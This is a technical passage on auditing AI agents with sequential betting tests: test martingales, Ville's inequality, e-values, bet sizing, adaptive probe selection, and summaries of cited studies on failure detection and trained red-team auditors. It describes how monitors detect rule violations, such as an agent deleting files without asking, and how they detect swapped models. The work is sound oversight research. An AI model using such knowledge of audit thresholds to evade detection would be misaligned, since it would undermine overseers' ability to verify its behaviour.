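| Episode | Outcome | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.8 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.8 | 11.80 |
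| 6 | 1 | 4.8 | 56.6 |

At an error level of 5%, the auditor rejects the claim when the capital reaches $1/\alpha = 20$, which happens here at the sixth probe. This is fast, since an agent with a 24% violation rate produces three or more violations in six episodes only about 15% of the time.

The factors have a familiar meaning. A violation is 4.8 times as probable at a rate of 24% as at a rate of 5%, and a compliant episode is 0.8 times as probable (76% against 95%). The capital is therefore a likelihood ratio: it gives how many times more probable the observed outcomes are at 24% than at 5%. In general a bet of $\lambda$ amounts to backing the violation rate

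$$r = q + \lambda\, q(1-q),$$

which runs from $q$ at $\lambda = 0$ up to 100% at $\lambda = 1/q$. Here the auditor happened to back the true rate.

With $\lambda = 4$, the capital reaches 20 if there are two violations in the first 2 episodes, three in the first 10, four in the first 18, or five in the first 26. This is much stricter than checking the p-value after every episode, which can lead to rejection after a single violation.

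When D's true rate is exactly 5%, the betting test has a 1.9% chance of falsely rejecting within 20 episodes, compared with 10.4% for the repeated p-value. Within 50 episodes, the chances are 2.6% and 14.5%. The betting test loses little power. At the true rate of 24%, it rejects within 20 episodes 70% of the time, compared with 74% for the ordinary test of exactly 20 episodes. The betting auditor can also stop early or continue past episode 20, and by episode 50 the chance of rejection is 96%.

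### Ville's inequality and its proof

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. If $M_t$ is a test supermartingale under the null hypothesis, then

$$P\bigl(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{for some } t\bigr) \le \alpha.$$

The proof is short enough to give in full. Let $T$ be the first round in which the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, and set $T = \infty$ if it never does. Choose any number $n$ and imagine an auditor who stops betting at round $T$ or round $n$, whichever comes first. This auditor's final capital is the starting unit plus the changes in every round actually played:

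$$M_{\min(T,n)} = 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{T \ge t\}\,(M_t - M_{t-1}).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{T \ge t\}$ equals 1 if the auditor is still playing in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. Its value depends only on whether the capital reached $1/\alpha$ in the first $t-1$ rounds, so the history $H_{t-1}$ determines it. Given that history, the expected change $M_t - M_{t-1}$ is zero or negative, and multiplying it by 0 or 1 cannot make it positive. Every term of the sum therefore has an expected value of at most zero, and

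$$E[M_{\min(T,n)}] \le 1.$$

The next step is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its mean. Whenever $T \le n$, the final capital is at least $1/\alpha$. In all other cases it is at least zero. So

$$1 \ge E[M_{\min(T,n)}] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(T \le n), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P(T \le n) \le \alpha.$$

The same bound, $\alpha$, holds for every $n$. As $n$ grows, the probability that the capital has reached the threshold by round $n$ rises towards the probability that it ever does. Since none of these probabilities exceeds $\alpha$, their limit cannot exceed $\alpha$ either, which completes the proof.

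An auditor who rejects when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore meets the requirement for an adaptive audit, and stopping earlier can only remove rejections.

The optional stopping theorem is a related result with a stronger conclusion, that the expected value of a martingale at a stopping time equals its starting value. It needs extra conditions, for example that the auditor must stop by some fixed round, or that the process stays within fixed bounds until the auditor stops. Without such a condition, the equality can fail. Suppose D's rate is exactly 5%, and an auditor starts with capital 1, bets 4 in every round and stops once the capital falls below 0.1. Every round is a fair bet, but the capital shrinks towards zero in the long run, so the auditor is certain to stop eventually. The average final capital is therefore below 0.1, even though the starting capital was 1.

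Ville's inequality holds without such conditions. Its proof uses only the fair-game property up to a fixed round $n$ and the fact that the capital is never negative. For the same reason, $E[M_\tau] \le 1$ holds for every stopping time $\tau$, even when the equality fails.

The ban on negative capital is essential. In the casino system called a "martingale", a gambler doubles the stake after each loss, and with unlimited credit would be certain to finish one unit ahead. An auditor may also raise the bet after losses but can never stake more than the remaining capital, so the system can't guarantee a profit.

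### From Ville to e-values

Ville published the inequality in his 1939 thesis and called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin. A gambler who starts with one unit and keeps playing to win the casino's whole capital is unlikely to succeed. Ville also proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy that starts with one unit and never goes into debt would make the gambler infinitely rich if the event happened. His work gave probability a meaning in terms of bets, and the use of capital as evidence comes from it.

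In the 1940s Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis, the statistics of experiments without a fixed sample size. His tests also tracked a likelihood ratio, but he fixed the stopping rule beforehand, with one boundary for rejecting the null hypothesis and another for accepting it. In the late 1960s Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins dropped the acceptance boundary. In their tests, a researcher who has not yet rejected the null hypothesis may keep collecting data, as in the betting test here.

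According to Ramdas and colleagues, these ideas were a niche topic until about 2017. By then Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had rebuilt much of probability theory on games between a forecaster and a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. Several groups, including Peter Grünwald's and Aaditya Ramdas's, then found general ways to test claims that allow many different distributions, such as the simple claim "at most 5%". Ramdas and colleagues also report that any anytime-valid method that no other method beats outright must be based on nonnegative martingales. An auditor who wants this guarantee therefore has little reason to use different mathematics.

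### How much to bet

The null hypothesis guarantees that the auditor will probably not get rich if the claim is true. If the claim is false, getting rich depends on the bets, and the fixed bet of 4 does badly against agents that are only somewhat over the limit.

If an agent has a 10% violation rate, double the tolerated rate, then with $\lambda = 4$ the expected capital grows by 20% per episode and passes 80 million after 100 episodes. But a typical run of 100 episodes contains about ten violations, which leaves the auditor with $4.8^{10} \times 0.8^{90}$, or about 0.012. The average comes from extremely rare runs with many violations, so it is almost useless for predicting an auditor's actual result.

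The growth of the logarithm is a better guide. Because the capital is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and over a long audit this sum settles down to its average change per episode:

$$g = p \ln\bigl(1 + \lambda(1-q)\bigr) + (1-p)\ln(1 - \lambda q),$$

where $p$ is the true violation rate. For $\lambda = 4$ and $q = 0.05$ this is $1.569\,p - 0.223\,(1-p)$, which is zero at $p \approx 12.5\%$. Below that rate the auditor loses capital on this logarithmic average, even against an agent whose rate of 10% clearly breaks the 5% limit. The auditor then has less than an even chance of ever reaching 20.

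The bet with the fastest growth is the one that backs the true rate, $\lambda = (p-q)/(q(1-q))$. Dividing $\ln 20$ by the growth per episode gives a rough idea of how long the auditor needs:

| True rate | Best bet | Episodes to reach 20 with the best bet | Episodes to reach 20 with a bet of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 145 | Capital shrinks |
| 15% | 2.11 | 43 | 66 |
| 24% | 4.00 | 14 | 14 |
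| 40% | 7.37 | 5 | 6 |

These figures are somewhat too low because the capital usually jumps past 20. At 24%, the exact average is about 18 episodes. The criterion comes from John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling. Leo Breiman showed in 1961 that, for independent outcomes and a very strict error level, it also minimises the expected time to reach the threshold.

The auditor does not know the true rate, so before each episode they estimate it from earlier outcomes and place the bet that would be best if the estimate were right. The bet is still predictable, so the guarantee holds however bad the estimate is.

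Betting on the raw share of violations so far would be dangerous. If the first episode is a violation, the share is 100%, the matching bet is 20, and a compliant second episode reduces the capital to zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate. Suppose the auditor adds ten imaginary episodes with one violation, and bets nothing whenever the estimate is below 5%. On the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the capital after each episode is then 0.95, 0.91, 1.51, 1.35, 3.85, 15.4. The auditor who guessed 24% from the start has already rejected the null hypothesis, while the auditor who learns the rate from the outcomes needs at least one more episode. But if the agent's true violation rate is 10%, the learning auditor will do far better in the long run.

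Another remedy is to split the starting capital over several bets. An auditor could put a third of a unit into each of three accounts, which bet 1, 4 and 10 in every round. After the same six outcomes, one unit in each account would have grown to 6.4, 56.6 and 144.7, so the auditor's total is the average of these, 69.2. An average of test supermartingales is also a test supermartingale, provided that the auditor fixes the weights before seeing outcomes. The total is always at least a third of what the best of the three bets would have earned alone. At D's true rate, it takes about five extra episodes to make up a factor of three.

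The auditor can also spread the capital over a range of rates above 5%. The total is then a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the weighted range of rates explains the data than a rate of exactly 5%. The weights describe how the auditor divided the capital, and the guarantee holds even if no one believes they reflect how probable the rates are.

The better remedy depends on what the auditor knows beforehand. A short audit of 10 to 50 episodes leaves little time to learn, so a mixture over a few plausible rates seems the safer default. In a long audit the initial choice matters less, as long as the auditor never bets the whole capital.

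### Handing the audit to someone else

Suppose the first auditor's budget runs out after the fifth episode, with the capital at 11.8. A second auditor can take over, choose new probes and bets, and needs to multiply the capital by only 1.7 to reject. The combined record is a single test martingale and remains valid even if the second auditor stepped in because 11.8 looked promising. But the second auditor must start from the current capital, not from its earlier peak.

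This works because, under the null hypothesis, a test martingale's expected future value never exceeds its current value, whatever has happened so far. An *e-process* is a weaker kind of evidence process that need not have this property. It is a nonnegative process whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at every stopping time. Every test martingale is an e-process. Rejecting when an e-process reaches $1/\alpha$ also keeps the probability of a false rejection at or below $\alpha$, so the difference doesn't matter to an auditor who follows one process from beginning to end.

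To find out whether the provider has swapped the model, an auditor might test the claim that an agent's violation rate stays the same throughout the audit, whatever its value. Since the constant rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, every bet on the next outcome would favour the auditor under at least one of these rates. The only test supermartingales for this claim are therefore processes that never grow, so they can't provide evidence against it.

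Ramdas and colleagues explain the way round this. The auditor plays a separate game against each possible constant rate, all with the same outcomes, and reports the lowest capital among them. In the form known as universal inference, that is

$$E_t = \frac{\text{probability of the outcomes under the alternative}}{\text{highest probability that any constant rate gives them}}.$$

As an alternative, take an agent whose first outcome is a coin toss and whose later outcomes repeat the previous one with probability 90%. After the outcomes 0, 1 the numerator is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, the denominator is 0.25, and $E_2 = 0.20$. A violation in the third episode would raise the value to 0.30, and a compliant episode would lower it to 0.03. If the agent has a constant violation rate of 90%, which satisfies the claim, the expected value after the third episode is

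$$0.9 \times 0.304 + 0.1 \times 0.034 \approx 0.28.$$

That is an expected gain of 38% in one round under a true null hypothesis. The process is still valid when counted from the start, because it has already fallen from 1 to 0.20. But a second auditor who distrusted the earlier records might open a new account with capital 1 at this point and multiply it by the later growth of the process. That auditor would then expect to gain even though the null hypothesis is true. A test martingale can be restarted in this way and remain valid.

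An auditor who inherits an e-process can validly continue it, still computed from the first outcome, or multiply its value at the handover by the capital from a new game that is fair given everything known at that time. Switching partway from one e-process to another, by taking the value of the first and the later growth of the second, is not guaranteed to be valid. The same switch between test martingales is valid because it only changes the bets.

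Auditors who work in parallel can also pool their final values. According to Koobs and Koning's work on combining studies, auditors can multiply the values if the data are independent, and take a weighted average if the data may depend on each other in any way. Independent audits that end at 5 and 6 give a product of 30, which is enough to reject. If both auditors scored the same episodes, they may claim only the average, 5.5.

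### Evidence within a single episode

All the tests so far make one bet per episode. An auditor who knows the probabilities behind the agent's actions can bet on every action. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the agent behaves exactly like a trusted reference version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the auditor suspects that it behaves more like $\pi_{\text{alt}}$. The likelihood ratio of an entire trajectory contains the agent's factors and the environment's factors. The environment's factors are the same for both models, so they cancel:

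$$L_J = \prod_{j=0}^{J} \frac{\pi_{\text{alt}}(a_j \mid c_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid c_j)}.$$

The auditor therefore doesn't have to model the tools or the user at all. Under the null hypothesis $L_J$ is a test supermartingale over the actions. The expected value of the next factor is

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c_j)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{alt}}(a \mid c_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c_j)} \le 1,$$

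where the sum runs over the actions that the reference can take.

Suppose the reference version begins by searching for duplicates in 20% of runs and, after searching, deletes without asking in 3% of cases. The auditor suspects that an altered version begins with a search in 60% of runs and then deletes without asking in 15% of those cases. If the agent begins with a search, the capital rises from 1 to 3. The tool returns a list of duplicates, which leaves the capital unchanged. If the agent then deletes without asking, the capital rises to 15. A second episode that also begins with a search raises it to 45, and the auditor can reject before the agent deletes anything in that episode, because searching is evidence of a changed agent even though it is not a violation.

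The guarantee requires $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to be correct, because an error in it can push the expected factor above 1. The test therefore suits developers, who have the reference weights. A poor guess for $\pi_{\text{alt}}$ reduces the test's power but doesn't affect the guarantee, because the numerator can come from any probability distribution.

Sadhuka and colleagues use a similar ratio where nobody knows the action probabilities. In their method, E-valuator, a verifier model scores each action, and the null hypothesis is that the trajectory will end in success. The evidence after $t$ actions is

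$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)},$$

the probability of the scores so far among failing trajectories divided by their probability among successful ones. The scores within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way. With the exact probabilities, $M_t$ would be a test martingale and the threshold could be $1/\alpha$.

In practice the method has to estimate the ratio from labelled trajectories. At each step, a simple classifier predicts success from the scores so far, and Bayes' rule turns its prediction into an estimate of $M_t$. Because the denominator is an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues do not use the threshold $1/\alpha$. Instead, they run the process on a separate set of successful trajectories, record the highest value each one reaches, and set the threshold near the top of these values. They add a safety margin in case the set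 is unrepresentative. With their way of dividing the error level, an overall limit of 5% requires at least 116 successful trajectories in this set, and with fewer the method never raises an alarm.

The tests of E-valuator used six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks and three agents. The results below are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, at a permitted false alarm rate of 40%.

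| Method | False alarms among successful runs | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |

The method that used an estimated ratio but kept a Ville threshold exceeded the permitted rate on four of the six datasets. It also lowers the threshold at random in the last step, which is valid for an exact test martingale. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute the excess to estimation error, which is a risk for anyone who puts a fitted model in the denominator and still rejects at 20.

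E-valuator also saved computing time by stopping runs early when it flagged them as failing. On the MATH dataset, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy with 84% of the tokens. At a permitted error rate of 30%, E-valuator flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every competing method took at least 6.8. Error rates of 30% or 40% may suit a tool for saving tokens, but they are far too high for an audit.

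A verifier with well-calibrated scores does not solve the problem by itself. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which the verifier accurately assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of trajectories and a 50% chance to the rest. Successes are so rare here that about half of them are in the low-scoring group. Flagging every trajectory with a score below 1% therefore flags about half of all successful trajectories, far more than the 1% false alarm rate someone might expect from that threshold.

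### Why the real error rate is below 5%

In the running example, with a true rate of exactly 5% and a constant bet of 4, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is about 2.7%. Ville's inequality allows 5%. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference by keeping the amounts that the proof throws away. For a threshold $b$ and an audit of at most $N$ episodes, they prove that

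$$1 = b\,P(T \le N) + V + D + R.$$

$V$ is the expected *overshoot*, the amount by which the capital exceeds $b$ when it crosses, counted as zero if it does not cross. $D$ is the expected loss of capital before crossing because the bets are worse than fair. $R$ is the expected capital left in audits that have not crossed by episode $N$. The proof of Ville's inequality drops $D$ when it bounds the expected capital by 1, and drops $V$ and $R$ when it applies Markov's inequality.

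When the true rate is exactly 5%, the bets are fair, so $D$ is zero. For $b = 20$, the starting unit then divides as follows.

| Length of audit | $20 \times P(T \le N)$ | Overshoot $V$ | Capital left $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 episodes | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 50 episodes | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the long run, overshoot accounts for all of the slack. The capital can cross the threshold only on a violation, which multiplies it by 4.8, as in the jump from 11.8 to 56.6. The capital at the moment of crossing averages about 36.5, so the long-run false alarm rate is about $1/36.5$, or 2.7%. Overshoot nearly halves the false alarm rate here, although Ramdas and colleagues describe it as a minor effect and Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice. Their description is reasonable for small bets, but audits for rare violations call for large ones, so overshoot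 should have a similar effect in those audits.

If the agent's true rate is 1%, almost the entire unit goes into $D$. The capital's expected value falls by 16% in every episode, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is about 0.02%.

For a likelihood ratio, the same calculation gives the power of the test. De la Peña and colleagues show that $R$, computed under the null hypothesis, equals the probability of failing to reject by episode $N$ when the alternative is true. The 0.30 in the table is therefore the chance that the auditor misses D's 24% rate within 20 episodes, which matches the 70% power given earlier. $R$ also limits later false alarms, because the chance of ever crossing exceeds the chance of crossing by episode $N$ by at most $R/b$. A calculation for 50 episodes therefore places the lifetime false alarm rate between 2.6% and 2.8%.

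An auditor could lower the threshold to use up the slack. One of their examples tests a rate of 50% against an alternative of 60%, with at most 150 outcomes. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 13.15 raises the false alarm rate from 2.95% to 4.99% and the power from 64% to 71%. The guarantee for 13.15 no longer holds if the audit continues past outcome 150. For exponentially distributed waiting times, they also find a lower threshold that remains valid however long the audit runs. Using 16 instead of 20 cuts the average number of observations under the alternative from 121 to 113.

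Estimating such a threshold by simulation is risky because even a large simulation can contain too few of the rare audits in which the capital becomes very large. When de la Peña and colleagues simulated two million audits for a test of 50% against 90%, simply counting the crossings suggested a threshold of 14.29 instead of the correct 16.66.

A lowered threshold also has to keep the error rate below 5% for every agent that satisfies the claim, and calculating it requires assuming a particular plan for the bets. That assumption fails if the auditor changes the bets in response to the transcripts or hands the audit to a colleague who bets differently. The threshold of 20 remains valid for every predictable choice of bets.

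## Choosing the next probe from earlier outcomes

An auditor who has seen two violations in D will want to go back to D. For the every-probe claim, going back is no more likely to cause a false alarm than taking the four kinds in strict rotation. The choice of probe affects only how soon the audit finds a real failure, but it can make a very large difference to that.

### Why the choice cannot cause a false alarm

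Let $\pi_t(x)$ be the probability, given the history, that the auditor asks probe $x$ in round $t$. Under a strict rotation it is always 0 or 1. Under a hunch, nobody may be able to write it down. Let

$$f_t(x, y) = 1 + \lambda_t(x)\,(y - q)$$

be the factor by which the capital changes if the auditor asks probe $x$ and the outcome is $y$, where $\lambda_t(x)$ is the bet the auditor would place on that probe. If the every-probe claim is true, no probe has a violation probability above $q$, so for every $x$

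$$E[f_t(x, Y_t) \mid H_{t-1}, X_t = x] \le 1.$$

The rule for picking probes only mixes these expectations:

$$E[M_t \mid H_{t-1}] = M_{t-1} \sum_x \pi_t(x)\, E[f_t(x, Y_t) \mid H_{t-1}, X_t = x] \le M_{t-1} \sum_x \pi_t(x) = M_{t-1}.$$

A weighted average of numbers that are all at most 1 is at most 1, whatever the weights. The capital is therefore a test supermartingale under every rule for choosing the next probe, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

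Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, prove a general version for tests that draw on several sources of data. Their result would cover even an auditor who knew what the unasked probes would have produced in earlier rounds, because knowing the past doesn't help to predict a fresh outcome. The choice must still be predictable, meaning made before the auditor sees any of that round's outcomes, so an auditor who runs three probes and records only the most interesting one loses the guarantee.

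For the 20 kinds of probe that all had a violation rate of exactly 5%, checking p-values led to a false accusation 89% of the time. An auditor who uses a single test martingale and a constant bet of 4 has a long-run false alarm rate of 2.7% under every rule for choosing the next probe. The chance of a violation is 5% in every round whichever kind the auditor picks, so the choice doesn't change the distribution of outcomes.

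### What a good choice is worth

With $\lambda = 4$, the logarithm of the capital changes on average by

$$0.24 \ln 4.8 + 0.76 \ln 0.8 = 0.207$$

for each probe in D, and by

$$0.01 \ln 4.8 + 0.99 \ln 0.8 = -0.205$$

for each probe in A, B or C. An auditor who always probes D reaches 20 in about $\ln 20 / 0.207$, or 15, probes. One who picks the four kinds equally often and puts everything into one pot of capital loses 0.102 per probe on average. That pot shrinks by about 10% per probe and tends to zero, although a quarter of the probes land on a kind with nearly five times the tolerated violation rate.

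An equal split among the four kinds still performs poorly with a smaller bet. The overall violation rate is 6.75%, and the best constant bet, 0.37, needs about 1,000 probes. Sampling in the proportions of real use is worse, because the violation rate is then 3.3%, which is below the limit, so no constant bet makes the capital grow.

| Where the auditor probes | How the auditor keeps the capital | Probes needed |
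|---|---|---|
| Only D | One pot, bet of 4 | 15 |
| Only D | Four pots, averaged, bet of 4 | 21 |
| All four kinds equally | Four pots, averaged, bet of 4 | 85 |
| All four kinds equally | One pot, bet of 0.37 | About 1,000 |
| All four kinds equally | One pot, bet of 4 | Capital tends to zero |

These figures come from growth rates and don't include overshoot at the threshold. In the designs that probe only D with a bet of 4, overshoot adds three or four probes.

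### One pot or several

In the rows with four pots, the auditor splits the starting unit equally among A, B, C and D, and each pot changes only when the auditor probes that kind. If each pot is scaled to start at 1, the auditor's total is the average of the four. The total reaches 20 when D's pot has grown by a factor of 80, even if the other three are empty. That growth takes about $\ln 80 / 0.207 \approx 21$ probes of D.

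Each pot remains a test supermartingale however the auditor moves between kinds. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows this by considering a pot's factor in each round. The factor is exactly 1 if the auditor probes another kind, and its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 if the auditor probes the pot's own kind. The expected factor given the history is a weighted average of these two cases, so it is also at most 1.

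The choice between one pot and four depends on how much searching the auditor expects to do. A single pot is the product of the four separate ones, so every compliant episode in A, B or C leaves the auditor less to bet on D. Seven compliant episodes outside D cut a single pot to 0.21, less than the 0.25 still in D's separate pot. After 15 such episodes, it takes 31 probes of D to bring a single pot to 20, but still only 21 with four pots. One pot is better for an auditor who already has good reason to suspect D, but almost everyone else should use several.

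He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared multiplying evidence over candidates with averaging it, for claims that at least one candidate in a list exceeds a threshold. The claim "at least one kind of situation has a violation rate above 5%" has the same form. On identical data, multiplying took 4.5 to 16 times as many trials as averaging in small recurrent networks, and 5 to 143 times as many in language models. Every irrelevant candidate tends to shrink the product. Averaging reduces the evidence only once, by a factor equal to the number of candidates, which raises the log-evidence needed by just the logarithm of that number.

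Learning the bets separately for each kind reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sandoval and colleagues' test multiplies over sources, and its faster version computes the best bet for each source in hindsight, then applies a penalty for using hindsight. For a kind with 12 episodes and no violations, the penalty divides the capital by 7.2. Three such kinds divide it by about 375, whereas splitting the unit four ways divides it by 4.

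The shares do not have to be equal. If the auditor gives D half of the unit, D's pot must grow by a factor of 40, which takes about 18 probes. Unequal shares also let the auditor add kinds that nobody had thought of at the start. A scheme by He and colleagues gives each new candidate a share when someone proposes it, with all shares adding up to at most 1. For example, the $j$-th kind could receive a share of $1/(j(j+1))$. The tenth kind's pot would then have to grow by a factor of 2,200, which takes about 37 probes if its violation rate is 24%. Only evidence gathered after the proposal counts towards a new kind's pot, which avoids the error of testing a hypothesis on the data that inspired it.

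Separate pots also let the auditor identify which kind of probe is over the limit. When a single pot reaches 20 after probes of several kinds, the auditor may conclude only that at least one of those kinds is over the limit. If every probe was in D, the auditor may conclude that D is. With four pots, the auditor may conclude this once D's own pot reaches 80, even after probing the other kinds. The pot for a kind within the limit has at most a 1 in 80 chance of ever reaching 80, so the chance of wrongly concluding that any kind is over the limit is at most 4 in 80, or 5%.

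An auditor who wants a list of failing kinds can accept a weaker guarantee in return for lower thresholds. Lin and colleagues limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong names on the list. With four kinds and a 5% rate, the auditor may name one kind if its pot holds at least 80, two if each holds at least 40, three if each holds at least 26.7, or all four if each holds at least 20. The limit holds at every stopping time and under any rule for choosing probes. If the auditor stops probing kinds once they are on the list, they stay on it.

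### Rules for finding the failing kind

The simplest adaptive rule is to probe whichever kind has the most capital. At first the auditor rotates through the kinds, because each compliant episode cuts the capital of the kind probed by 20%. After the first violation in D, D's capital is six times what it would have been after a compliant episode, so the auditor keeps probing D. On average, D's first violation comes at its fourth or fifth probe, after about 11 probes of the other kinds. The whole audit takes roughly 33 probes, compared with 85 for a strict rotation. A chance violation in A would also lead the auditor to keep probing A, but eight or nine compliant episodes would bring A's capital back to about the level of the others.

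A weakness of this *greedy* rule is that it favors the easiest kinds when several are failing. Researchers have studied the trade-off for decades as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. The gambler must divide plays between the machine that looks best and those played too little to judge. For an auditor, the arms are kinds of probe and the payout is the growth of the log capital.

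One standard solution is an *upper confidence bound*. The auditor gives each arm a score, made up of its estimated payout and a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more plays, and picks the highest. Sandoval and colleagues' version, SPRUCE, has to deal with an extra difficulty. The payout of an arm depends on the best bet for it, which the auditor does not know. SPRUCE therefore scores each arm by the growth that the best constant bet would have achieved in hindsight,

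$$\max_\lambda \frac{1}{N_x} \sum_{i:\, X_i = x} \ln\bigl(1 + \lambda (Y_i - q)\bigr) + \text{bonus},$$

where $N_x$ is the number of plays of arm $x$ so far. In the long run, the capital grows as fast as that of an auditor who knew the best arm and the best bet from the beginning. In simulations, Sandoval and colleagues found that SPRUCE's growth rate eventually matched that of a rule that always played the best arm. The growth rates of rotation and random choice were barely above zero.

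The word "eventually" matters because the bonus is large early in an audit. Its largest term is $\sqrt{8 b \gamma \ln(\zeta t + 1)/N_x}$, where $b$ is the largest possible factor in one round (20 when the limit is 5%), $\gamma$ must exceed 2, and the auditor chooses $\zeta$. With $\gamma$ close to 2 and $\zeta = 1$, this term is still about 10 after 12 probes of each kind, while the growth it should help detect is 0.207, so SPRUCE hardly differs from a rotation at that stage. A much smaller $\zeta$ would help, but the theorem is about very strict error levels and long audits, so it gives little guidance for an audit of 50 episodes.

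Lin and colleagues use a randomised rule. For each kind not yet on the list, the auditor draws a number from a normal distribution centred on that kind's average log growth, then probes the kind with the largest number. The distribution is wider for kinds that have had fewer probes, so those kinds occasionally get the largest number.

They compared this rule with greedy and uniform sampling in two experiments on real data, each with a permitted false discovery rate of 10%. In the first, the task was to find which of 140 jokes had a negative average rating. Over 500 repetitions, the randomised rule found more of them than either alternative for the same number of ratings. In the second, the task was to find which of 500 streams of text from a language model contained a hidden statistical watermark. The greedy rule was ahead at first because it quickly dealt with the obvious cases, but the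 randomised rule later overtook it. Greedy sampling is therefore probably good enough for an auditor who needs only one failure to justify a "fail" verdict, while the randomised rule is the better choice for an auditor who wants the complete list.

All these rules choose from probes that already exist, but building a realistic test situation can take more work than running it. Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, treat deciding what to build as a separate problem. Their auditor wants to know which of several known language models is behind an interface, and looks for the collection of probes that takes the least work to build and includes, for every pair of models, at least one probe that distinguishes them. For the file-managing agent, suppose the auditor wants to know whether the provider has deployed the version with D repaired. The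 two versions behave identically in A, B and C, so only situations from D are worth building.

### Predicting failures and restarting the bet

Real requests do not come sorted by type, so an auditor with a large pool of unlabelled requests can train a model to predict which ones the agent will get wrong, and retrain it after each outcome. A poor predictor wastes probes but does not weaken the guarantee against false alarms, because it is trained only on earlier outcomes.

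The automated auditor of Zhou and colleagues converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fits a group of small neural networks to the scores so far. If the networks predict that a large enough subgroup falls below the performance threshold, the auditor samples from the worst such subgroup. Otherwise it samples from the half of the pool with the lowest confidence bounds on predicted performance, so that it keeps exploring where its predictions are uncertain.

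Mishra and colleagues train the model that chooses the probes. Their best trained auditor exposed breaches of 12 of the flight-booking agent's 20 rules, while an untrained model more than seven times as large exposed breaches of only seven. The training reward encourages breadth by giving full credit for the first breach of a rule in an episode, half credit for the second and nothing after that, with a bonus for rules that have rarely been broken before. A test martingale for one rule requires the auditor to make the agent break that rule in several episodes, so an auditing model built for that purpose should have a different reward.

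A predictor needs outcomes to learn from, and the early ones will mostly be compliant, so an auditor who bets throughout will use up the capital during the search. The auditor could instead run four episodes of each kind with $\lambda = 0$, which keeps the capital at 1, then commit a single pot to the kind that looks worst. If that is D, the audit takes about 31 probes in all. But D has a 33% chance of showing no violation in four episodes, and any violations it does show in that phase add nothing to the evidence.

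Zhou and colleagues instead divide the starting capital among possible starting dates. The auditor fixes shares $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that add up to 1 and begins betting the share $w_j$ in round $j$. At round $t$ the evidence is

$$E_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j \prod_{k=j}^{t} f_k(X_k, Y_k),$$

so a share that begins late has lost nothing in the rounds before. Suppose the auditor sees 40 compliant episodes outside D before turning to D, with a constant bet of 4. A single pot has then fallen to 0.00013 and needs 58 probes of D to reach 20. If the auditor had spread the unit evenly over 100 starting dates, the shares already in play would still hold 0.05 between them, mostly in those that began recently. They need about 29 probes of D, and the shares that start later reduce this a little further.

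### The experiments of Zhou and colleagues

Zhou and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated AI system that answered questions from GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions at three levels of education. They planted failures of three sizes in chemistry, concentrated at the higher levels, and also simulated a system with no failure. A failure counted if it covered at least 5% of the questions, and the error level was 5%. They ran each method on 100 simulated audits in each condition, once with an existing pool of questions and once with questions written by a language model.

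Three auditors followed strategies fixed in advance. One sampled evenly across the known groups, one used a predictor trained beforehand, and one, the "oracle," knew where the failure was. The adaptive auditor did not know the groups and learned from embeddings instead. It used four forms of evidence, which had either fixed or learned bets and either one or multiple starting dates.

The oracle could reach a decision in 15 to 25 observations. The adaptive method with learned bets and multiple starting dates detected failures more often than the other adaptive methods. Multiple starting dates made little difference when the bets were fixed. Zhou and colleagues explain that a learned bet can adapt to the failure once the auditor has found it, but without a restart, the bets must work well from the first round. The adaptive methods clearly outperformed both uniform sampling and the predictor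 trained beforehand.

The two weaker fixed strategies often cleared a system with a planted failure. Their audits were weak, like that of the auditor who never leaves A. When the system had no failure, the adaptive auditors needed many more observations to clear it, because they kept finding its weakest areas and so collected evidence for a pass more slowly.

No method reported a failure in the sound system. This agrees with the theory but tests it only weakly, because a hundred audits without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%.

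The second experiment used a real system that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, in 28 categories. Human annotators had labelled 81 notes in every category, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in individual categories. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 83%, so this system, like the file-managing agent, meets the standard on average but fails it in some areas.

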